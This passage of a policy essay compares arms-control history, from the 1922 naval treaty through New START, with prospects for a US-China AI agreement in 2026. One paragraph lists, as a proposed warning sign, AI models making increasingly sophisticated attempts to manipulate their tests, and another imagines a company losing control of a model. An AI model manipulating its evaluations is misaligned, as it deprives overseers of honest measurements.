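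Most of the states on that list had no powerful enemy looking for an opportunity to attack them, so the list is less reassuring than its length suggests. Pauly's four cases of pressure on unfriendly governments are a harder test. The United States later attacked three of the four: Iraq, Libya and Iran. Disarmament may not have been the cause, though, because hostility could explain both the demands for disarmament and the later attacks.

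Unfriendly states have also been attacked while building their nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Iran had gone further than either, and kept the ability to build a weapon quickly as insurance. Threatening to use that ability risked provoking the attack Iran wanted to avoid, and *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) concludes that this is what happened.

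North Korea did better partly because of its location. Perkovich notes that it could devastate Seoul with conventional weapons if attacked, and that it had obtained plutonium before anyone detected it. Libya never had such protection or the ability to make nuclear weapons. The programme it gave up could have protected it only after many more years, and might have been bombed before then.

Perkovich draws a different lesson, that adversaries of the United States or Israel who seek nuclear weapons can expect sanctions, sabotage and eventually bombing. His account of what happened is more convincing, but his lesson is little use to a government that expects to be attacked whether it builds or disarms. Such a government may build faster and hide more. In the Brown interview, Pauly worried that Iran's next leaders would conclude that they "didn't go for the bomb soon enough".

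There are some signs of that reaction. Chatham House cites a Reuters report that prominent figures in the Iranian regime want to leave the NPT and build a weapon. It also finds growing public support for national nuclear weapons in Turkey, Poland and South Korea. But Perkovich thinks America's friends worry more that it will fail to defend them than that it will attack them. Their interest in nuclear weapons is better evidence of doubts about alliance promises than of a reaction to what happened to Libya.

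The lesson can influence negotiations even if it is wrong. Das expects countries to ask for security guarantees before talks begin, to insist that China or the European Union take part, and to hold back part of their programmes as insurance against an American attack. Holding back part of a programme would weaken agreements and make inspections more contentious.

### What carries over to AI

Governments may see advanced AI as protection if it helps them defend their networks, find an enemy's forces or keep up with a rival's weapons, and they would then want to keep some of that capability in reserve. A pause that left chips and trained staff in place would give each side leverage against cheating, as monitored enrichment did for Iran. But Iran's experience also shows that a rival may treat a capability held in reserve as a reason to attack before anyone uses it.

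Inspection can expose a state in a similar way. In June 2025 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, about an enrichment facility at Isfahan. Israel attacked on the day inspectors were due to visit. No public evidence shows that Israel used the declaration to choose targets, and the IAEA does not know whether the strikes damaged the facility. But after the attack Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites, in violation of its safeguards agreement. In November 2026 the agency was still asking for design information about the facility and access to the uranium. It had also noticed regular traffic around the tunnels where Iran is believed to store the uranium. Dumbacher warns that attacks like these encourage other states with nuclear ambitions to hide their work.

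AI facilities could become targets as well. Iranian drones hit data centres in the United Arab Emirates during the war. A large data centre is hard to hide because it shows up in satellite images and uses a lot of electricity, so an enemy would learn little from a declaration of its location. An attacker would gain more from knowing which sites train the most capable models, or how their power and cooling work. A government might let inspectors count chips but refuse to give them that information. Honest declarations would be riskiest for small sites that a rival has not found, which are also the sites an inspector would most want to know about.

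The United States restricts chip exports to China for military as well as commercial reasons, so Chinese leaders could doubt that complying with an AI agreement alone would end the restrictions. Pauly expects a promise to lift existing sanctions to be harder to make believable than a promise not to attack, because lifting sanctions requires the government to act. An American negotiator could reduce Chinese leaders' doubt by tying specific restrictions to specific Chinese steps.

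Pauly also points out that some threats lose their force once the other side complies. "If you race, we will have to race too" may look like such a threat, and it is more reassuring than a threat of sanctions or bombing. But it reassures a rival only if the state making it would prefer a joint pause to its own lead.

The comparison is weakest for the two leading AI powers. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so neither could overthrow the other's government by bombing, as NATO helped to do in Libya. Both would also accept limits, whereas Libya and Ukraine disarmed while the states that made them promises kept their weapons. The fear of being attacked after disarming would return if either government came to believe AI could disable its nuclear forces. Fearon and his critics disagree about whether that is possible.

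Countries that host large data centres but have no nuclear weapons are closer to Libya's or Ukraine's position. If an AI agreement required them to close facilities or report on them in detail, they would have good reason to ask who would defend them afterwards. Ukraine's experience would also give them reason to reject a promise of consultations alone.

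## Arms limits between rival powers: exits, secret cheating and renewed deals

Libya and Ukraine could do little to punish the states that broke promises to them. Rivals of similar strength can retaliate, so arms agreements between them are the closest precedent for an AI deal between the United States and China.

In May 2026, a week before a summit between Trump and Xi, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published *AI Dialogue with China*. The paper advises the United States to talk to China about AI but sign nothing, because a formal limit holds back a side that honours it and gives an advantage to a side that doesn't. It cites Japan, which openly left the 1922 naval treaty, and the Soviet Union, which stayed in the 1972 ban on biological weapons while secretly making them. R Street blames both failures on weak verification and how little the two countries stood to lose by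 defecting, and adds that AI has nothing like naval tonnage to count.

It favors voluntary norms and crisis channels like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline is an awkward example because the two governments set it up by signing a memorandum in 1963, though the memorandum didn't limit any weapons.

### The naval treaties, 1922 to 1936

The Washington treaty limited *capital ships*, the battleships and battlecruisers that were the strategic weapons of their day. The text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), from Foreign Relations of the United States, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each in the long run, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty named the ships each navy could keep. The three largest navies had to make their surplus ships unfit for combat within six months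 and finish scrapping them within eighteen. They also agreed not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines.

Japan accepted a limit of 60 percent of American tonnage in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty because it expected to lose an arms race. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) quotes Japan's navy minister telling colleagues that keeping the stronger powers "tied down" to the ratio was to Japan's advantage. Competition then moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well.

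The London treaty also helped destroy the system. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan's prime minister needed the emperor's help to get it approved over the objections of hardline admirals. A gunman shot the prime minister six weeks later, and he eventually died of the wound. Over the next few years, the hardliners drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts in the navy. This was a type shift in Patell and Guest's sense, since different people now ran the navy.

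The Washington treaty ran until the end of 1936, and Article XXIII (copy held by the National Library of New Zealand) required two years' notice to end it then. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Ambassador Saito said in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan could no longer accept a fixed ratio, but had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement" and wanted a new agreement. That assurance was false, as the Japanese navy was already designing the Yamato class, battleships nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed.

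Japan's exit was lawful, and American officials knew it. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, Davis advised Washington not to condemn Japan for "doing something she has a legal right to do". He thought Japan's illegal act was its violation of a separate treaty on China.

R Street therefore misreads this case. It says Japan started unrestricted construction in 1934, but the limits applied for two more years, and it blames poor verification for an exit that Japan announced in writing. Imperfect verification had little to do with why the treaty ended, although foreigners could count ships but not weigh them, and several Japanese cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit.

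### Whether the limits hurt those who kept them

Samuel Eliot Morison, an admiral and historian of the US Navy in the Second World War, blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless and believed the navy would have been better prepared without them. Costlow argues, more carefully, that the treaties led politicians to expect further limits, which made them reluctant to pay for ships they might soon have to scrap. Britain and the United States then rearmed slowly, and Japan saw an opportunity. A Japanese government paper of September 1941 warned that American naval strength "will surpass the naval power of our Empire after next autumn". This is the reasoning in Fearon's model of preventive war.

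But the treaties did not require most of the American weakness. Walsh (1944), in *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*, reports that between the Washington conference and January 1929, Japan laid down or funded 125 naval vessels and the United States 11. Walsh was a senator who had long campaigned for a bigger navy, and his figures count a submarine the same as a cruiser. They put Britain behind Japan, with 74 vessels, but according to the Naval Institute's history, Britain laid down almost twice as much tonnage as the American and Japanese navies combined. Still, the United States was clearly building much less than the treaties allowed.

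Congress did not authorise a fleet of full treaty size until 1934, or a larger one until May 1938, seventeen months after the limits expired. In February 1939 the House of Representatives voted 205 to 168 against spending $5 million on Guam's harbour, although treaties no longer prevented it.

Costlow would attribute some of this to habits the treaties had encouraged. But his first lesson is that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made. Britain had budgeted since 1919 on the assumption that it would fight no major war for ten years. If governments wanted smaller navies anyway, the treaties are not mostly to blame for them.

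Some historians think the limits helped the United States. John Kuehn makes this case in *Agents of Innovation*, and Pearlman (2010), in a review of the same title, finds it convincing. The navy could not build battleships or fortify islands west of Hawaii, so it put its effort into aircraft carriers, submarines, long-range ships and floating dry docks, which it later needed to cross the Pacific. *The Vinson‐Trammel Act* (Chambers) reports that in 1939 the United States had fifteen battleships and five carriers, while Japan had ten and six, though the United States had two oceans to guard.

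The other signatories did not stay bound by limits that Japan had abandoned. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in 1936 with what Naval Gazing (2019), a hobbyist's history site, calls *escalator clauses*. These let members exceed the limits if an outsider did so first, and the members used them in 1938 to build bigger battleships. The ban on fortifying islands probably hurt the United States, but its shortage of ships was mostly its own choice.

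### The Biological Weapons Convention

R Street's second example, the Biological Weapons Convention, is much stronger. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, largely through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other agents, and some tried to engineer antibiotic-resistant strains. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States voiced its suspicions publicly the next year, so R Street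 is wrong that the other members never saw the cheating coming. But they badly underestimated its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the laboratories, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

The Soviet Union's gains are harder to identify. The United States gave up very little under the convention, because President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969 after concluding that the country did not need such weapons. The Soviet weapons could have killed enormous numbers of people in a war. But a secret weapon cannot deter anyone, an attack would have risked nuclear retaliation, and no public evidence shows that the programme helped Moscow in any crisis. Russia has never let foreign inspectors into its military biological laboratories, so new evidence could change this judgement.

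Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. Without inspections, the United States could prove neither its own compliance nor Soviet cheating. A government that keeps to an AI limit nobody can check would have the same difficulty proving that it, or its rival, was complying or cheating.

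The cheating did not lead to a stricter biological treaty. Britain, Russia and the United States arranged visits to each other's sites in 1992, but the visits stopped within a few years. Members of the convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. The convention is good evidence against relying on an unverified ban. R Street uses it to argue against signing any agreement, but that conclusion follows only if AI limits cannot be verified either.

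### Deals between governments that accused each other of cheating

R Street leaves out the agreements Washington and Moscow reached while accusing each other of violations. The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. To stop either side from preparing a nationwide defence, it allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government claimed the radar was for tracking spacecraft and complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

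The Reagan administration declared the Krasnoyarsk radar a violation but kept negotiating. In December 1987 it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It also used a future treaty on long-range weapons as leverage, telling Moscow that there could be no such treaty until the radar was gone. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to demolish the radar, and the two countries signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991.

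Under the INF Treaty the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads, which differed between the two missiles, so they could check compliance without opening a missile.

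Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as planned. Russia began flight tests of a new cruise missile, the 9M729, later that decade. According to American intelligence, it tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some types of missile, and at short range from a mobile one, so that neither test alone looked like a breach. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty in 2014. Russia denied it and alleged that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned weapons. After years of fruitless talks, the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

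Longer inspections might not have caught the missile, because inspectors could visit only sites listed in the treaty. The military damage was limited, though, because the United States already had similar missiles on ships and aircraft, where the treaty allowed them. The Russian violation was also not the only reason the United States left. It was unhappy that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build as many ground-launched missiles as it liked.

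### From the ABM exit to the end of New START

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to leave the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union had warned that an American exit would be grounds for leaving START. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes that Russia nevertheless stayed in START and negotiated another treaty, the 2002 Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT). The two rivals thus kept making deals after an open exit, but on looser terms. SORT had no inspections of its own, and Russia abandoned START II, a stricter agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

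New START, which took effect in 2011, restored close checking. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each year, each side could make 18 short-notice inspections of the other. At a missile base, inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover as long as inspectors could still see how many there were. The warhead total was still inexact, partly because a bomber able to carry 16 to 20 weapons counted as one warhead.

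The United States extended New START in February 2021, eighteen months after leaving the INF Treaty over Russian cheating. Like Downs and Jones's argument about separate reputations, this suggests that a breach of one agreement need not end another, even with the same rival and the same kind of weapon. New START also had its own inspections, which helped.

Those inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would respect the limits. The United States also kept to the limits but withheld some of its own data in response, and it soon became unsure whether Russia was complying. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American report that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. RFE/RL reports that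 Thomas Wright, a former White House official, called the treaty's last years a "zombie extension".

In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump called it a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump wanted a better treaty instead. Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Negotiators reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding, but American officials did not confirm it.

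No binding limit has replaced New START. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The pledge is one sentence in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration sets out no steps towards limits, though Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A dialogue without binding limits is close to what R Street recommends for AI, and it leaves all three countries free to build more nuclear weapons.

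### What made breaches repairable

| Agreement | What the parties could count | How the breach or exit came to light | What the other side did | Next deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Ships, by type | Japan gave two years' notice in 1934 | Built up to the limits, then beyond them | 1936 treaty without Japan, with escalator clauses |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing | Accident in 1979, defector in 1989, admission in 1992 | Protested, then pressed for access | Site visits that soon stopped |
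| ABM Treaty: Soviet radar | Radars, launchers and interceptors | Satellites found it in 1983 | Made its removal a condition of START | START, much stricter |
| ABM Treaty: American exit | Radars, launchers and interceptors | The United States gave six months' notice in 2001 | Abandoned START II | SORT, looser |
| INF Treaty | Missiles, launchers and bases | American intelligence, about six years after the first tests | Negotiated, then left | None |
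| New START | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers | Russia announced its suspension in 2023 | Withheld data but kept to the limits | None so far |

Four of the five treaties limited things that the parties could count, and all four have ended, while the Biological Weapons Convention is still in force. Counting did not keep the treaties in force, but mainly shortened the time that cheating could go undetected. The Russian missile stayed hidden for about six years, and the Soviet biological programme stayed largely hidden for far longer.

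The Krasnoyarsk radar was the easiest breach to repair because it was a single large building that the Soviet Union could demolish in view of satellites. Nobody could confirm in the same way that every biological laboratory had stopped work. An undeclared data centre would be more like the radar, but a secretly trained AI model would be more like the laboratories, because a government could delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another.

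The other side's ability to respond mattered at least as much. Japan's two years' notice was useful because it gave the United States time to start building many ships, even if it was slow to do so. In an AI agreement, notice would help only if the departing state had to keep observing the limits until the notice period ended, and if that gave the others time to catch up. In the cases after 1945, nuclear weapons also ensured that no breach left the injured side helpless. Governments could therefore risk signing again with a cheat, but they might not do so if they thought AI could give the cheat a decisive strategic advantage.

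A change of leader may explain the renewed deals better than the factors above. Costlow points out that Reagan's approach to arms control changed little between 1983 and 1987, while the Soviet Union got a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. With so few cases, nobody can separate his influence from that of satellites, inspections or American pressure. Five of the six rows in the table also involve Washington and Moscow, so they are closer to one long relationship than to five independent tests.

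All these agreements are famous, mostly for how they succeeded or failed. R Street picked two failures, and anyone looking for recoveries would pick START. Quieter agreements get less attention, such as the 1972 accord on avoiding incidents between American and Soviet warships, which is still in force. As with alliances, there is no treaty to study where distrust prevented a deal.

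## The US-China record and the AI talks of 2026

The United States and China have no arms treaties with each other like those between Washington and Moscow. They judge each other by a mixed record of pledges, joint statements and trade deals, and each government thinks the other broke several of them.

### American complaints

The broken pledge closest in subject to AI was about hacking. In 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions over years of Chinese theft of company secrets. On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced that neither would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property over computer networks to help its own companies. The White House published the wording in a fact sheet. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, such as the operation that had taken some 22 million people's records from the US government's personnel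 office.

Intrusions did fall, but the sharp decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye, an American security company, reported in 2016 that the 72 groups it suspected of working from China had broken into about 60 networks in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. It attributed the decline to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and the American indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. If FireEye is right, the pledge mostly confirmed a change already under way, which is what Costlow says arms control usually does.

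The theft later picked up again. In December 2018 American prosecutors linked a hacking campaign to China's Ministry of State Security and charged two men over it, and the US government said the campaign violated the 2015 pledge. Laskai and Segal, in *A New Old Threat* (2018), report that the hacking had moved from the military to hackers connected with the ministry, who were better at hiding, so some of the earlier decline may have been a drop in detection. The timing also fits Pauly's argument about assurances. China held back when doing so might avert sanctions, and had less reason to once Trump imposed tariffs anyway.

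China denies the theft and points to American hacking. Leaked documents revealed in 2014, for example, that the National Security Agency had penetrated Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. American officials reply that their agencies spy for national security and do not pass secrets to companies. The pledge had no inspectors or any other way to settle such arguments, and the words "knowingly support" let either government blame private hackers. An AI agreement that relied on governments to answer for their companies would have the same weakness.

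On the day of the cyber pledge, Xi also told reporters at the White House that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2018 American officials were reporting anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of China's artificial islands there. China calls its installations defensive and accuses the United States of militarising the area with naval patrols. Xi stated an intention and did not define "militarise", so the two governments still disagree about whether he promised anything.

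The trade agreement of January 2020 was much more precise. China agreed to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, calculated that it bought 57 percent of the total it had committed to, and none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX explain part of the shortfall, and Bown thought the targets were unrealistic from the start. China made new purchase promises in May 2026, including 200 Boeing aircraft and $17 billion of farm goods a year, according to New Kerala's *White House Reveals Major US-China Trade and Iran Accords, Omits Taiwan* (2026). Aircraft are easy to count, but buying them on schedule would show little about whether a government would give up a military advantage.

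A newer complaint is about AI. By September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was accusing Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property through *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) mention the accusation in *AI Safety*, a set of comments by fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), an American think tank. Even if the accusation is true, it is not clear that China broke a promise. The 2015 pledge covers theft that a government carries out or knowingly supports, and it was written years before anyone could copy a model by asking it questions.

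### Chinese complaints

One of China's oldest grievances is over US arms sales to Taiwan. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said that these sales would not exceed recent levels and that it intended to reduce them gradually. Sales later far exceeded those levels. The United States replies that the reduction depended on China's peaceful approach to Taiwan, a condition that President Reagan spelled out in a private memorandum but that the communiqué only implies.

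China also objects to American exits from agreements. It was a party to the 2015 Iran deal, which the United States left. The United States later attacked Iran twice during negotiations. It has also left the Paris climate agreement twice, each time because a new president reversed his predecessor's decision to join.

In a June 2019 white paper, the Chinese government accused the United States of going back on its word three times during trade talks. In one example, the two governments issued a joint statement on 19 May 2018, which China's chief negotiator described as an agreement not to fight a trade war. Ten days later, the White House said it would go ahead with tariffs. In another white paper, from April 2025, the Chinese government said that it had honoured the 2020 trade agreement and that the United States had broken it. The US government also accuses China of breaking that agreement.

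The United States has repeatedly tightened and loosened its limits on AI chip sales to China. It restricted sales in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to meet those limits, then allowed it again within months. In December Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. But Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that licensed chips were still not reaching China in September 2026.

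Chinese officials particularly resent restrictions that the US imposes around high-level talks. The two governments agreed a tariff truce in Geneva on 12 May 2025, and the next day the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere could break American law. That September, two weeks after talks in Madrid, the department extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, it further restricted access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

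China has done similar things. Three weeks before the two leaders met in October 2025, it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, weapons and chipmaking machines. Trump had already accused it of violating the Geneva truce.

The published texts contain no American promise to leave the chip rules unchanged, so tightening them was probably not a breach. The tightening still adds to Chinese doubts that an AI agreement would bring lasting relief.

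### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

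Six months later Presidents Biden and Xi nevertheless affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their own accounts of the meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that it was not a formal agreement, because neither country's policy depended on the other's. The diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce the policy.

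The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for about two years. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes how Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and he expected the dialogue to begin within four to eight weeks. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that there would be a dialogue, in a statement published as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place about four months later, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

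Xi visited Washington later in September, and the two governments announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI". Yet CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the new name. The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy shows how easily one government can announce an agreement that the other's text does not contain.

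The September summit placed no limits on AI. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said it had produced "no specific new AI developments", and Trump said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is", according to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries would share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

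Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. China's official account, which Xiong (2026) reproduces in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, doesn't mention guardrails. It says Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

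The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he said both sides agreed that no *major* military operation should begin without human involvement. The second version is much narrower, because it would allow an AI system to select and attack a single vehicle on its own.

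The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention this agreement. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that the agreement appears in no written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how it would work.

| Date | What the leaders agreed | Where the words appear | What is missing |
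|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government's account of the meeting | Any way to check |
| May 2026 | To hold a dialogue on AI | Chinese foreign ministry statement, Bessent's remarks | An agenda |
| September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Two nearly identical official texts | Thresholds, staff and follow-up |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks | A definition |
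| November 2026 | Human involvement in military AI decisions | Bessent's interview | A text, and China's confirmation |

Public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not make clear whether it counted as the exchange both governments had promised for November. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What cheap promises can show

These steps require little of either country. Neither has to give up chips, delay a model or admit inspectors, and either could stop talking without violating a treaty. When the talks lapsed for two years after Geneva, neither side had to withdraw from any agreement.

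Steps that any government would take are poor evidence of reliability. In another invented example, China thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the United States would be a reliable partner on AI. If 95 percent of reliable states and 90 percent of unreliable ones would attend talks like these, American attendance raises that estimate only to 41 percent. The US government could instead report an embarrassing incident to China, such as an American company losing control of a model. If 60 percent of reliable states would do so, but only 10 percent of unreliable ones, the report raises the estimate from 40 to 80 percent.

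The incident channel is therefore the most promising step so far, provided that the governments use it to report bad news. It could be especially valuable in a cyber incident involving AI. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warn that governments could mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. But without agreed thresholds for reporting, the channel could also create new grievances. One government might accuse the other of concealing an incident that it had considered too minor to report.

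The unwritten promise on military AI is risky for the same reason as Xi's remark about the Spratly Islands. If China later deploys a weapon that picks its own targets, Americans may say it broke the Shenzhen agreement, and China may reply that it never agreed to such a limit.

### Can a pact work without trust?

The CEPA fellows expected little from the September summit. James Lewis said that none of China's past commitments had "particularly come to fruition", and Elly Rostoum thought that any force the 2015 cyber deal once had was "pretty much gone". Kevin Allison saw no realistic path to an AI agreement and predicted, at best, a working group, a hotline or a framework for more talks, which is roughly what followed. He was pessimistic because he thinks that the two governments mean different things by "risk" and that Beijing cares most about protecting the Communist Party, not because of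 broken promises. The outcome doesn't show whether distrust or a difference in aims was the real obstacle, since either would have led to it.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that the distrust will last but argues that a pact could work anyway. She once headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards in that field. She proposes that the governments agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. They would also agree beforehand which kinds of development must slow down or stop if those signs show danger approaching faster than safeguards can keep up.

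Neither country would have to accept a permanent speed limit or share the other's views on privacy and censorship. Wagman concedes that nobody can verify compliance perfectly, but she wants cheating to be detectable enough, and the consequences serious enough, that each government would comply out of self-interest. Her image of a brake may appeal to Beijing, because Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had already urged the two countries to "check brakes before setting off".

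Restraint in the repeated game did not require good character, which supports her on one point. But her brakes would take effect when dangerous capabilities were getting close, which is also when a government might see its best chance of a lasting lead and be most tempted to defect. Her insistence on early warning signs helps, because an earlier pause would begin when each side was further from such a lead.

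Her anti-money-laundering experience applies less well here. When the FATF publicly lists a country with weak controls, foreign banks become wary of dealing with it. No outside group could put similar pressure on the United States and China at once.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose a more modest start, with regular meetings at which technical experts share ways of testing models and reducing risks. Export controls and China's open-source models would be off the agenda. Red lines might come later, once the two sides had rebuilt a minimum of trust.

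Several Chinese scholars also favour narrow steps. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggests technical exchanges and exercises on AI risks. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would extend the 2024 nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia and add more detailed controls, so he evidently still thinks it worth building on. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incidents and testing, but warns that China would not accept rules set by the United States alone.

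Small steps build a record of reliability only if they include promises. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow an idea from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that the two countries could act in parallel, each adopting safeguards for its own reasons. This avoids the commitment problem, but a government that has promised nothing cannot show that it keeps its word. It can show that it takes the danger seriously, which may be just as useful if that is what its rival mainly doubts. To learn whether the other side is reliable, the two governments would need promises specific enough that a violation would be clear, such as reporting a defined type of incident within 48 hours.

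### Distrust or a conflict of interest

If either government would rather race even when it was sure the other would comply, the obstacle is that preference and not a commitment problem, so even a perfect record of kept promises could not produce a deal.

Trump's public statements suggest he would rather race. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes him as saying in July that America's goal must be "to dominate the future". In September he told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said that month he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. None of these statements mentions the cyber pledge or the missing purchases,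 so if Trump meant what he said, a better Chinese record would not have changed his preference.

Some American AI executives have described something closer to a commitment problem. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. His position suggests that he might accept restraint if rivals were bound too. But he cannot sign a treaty, and he has a commercial interest in whether his competitors slow down.

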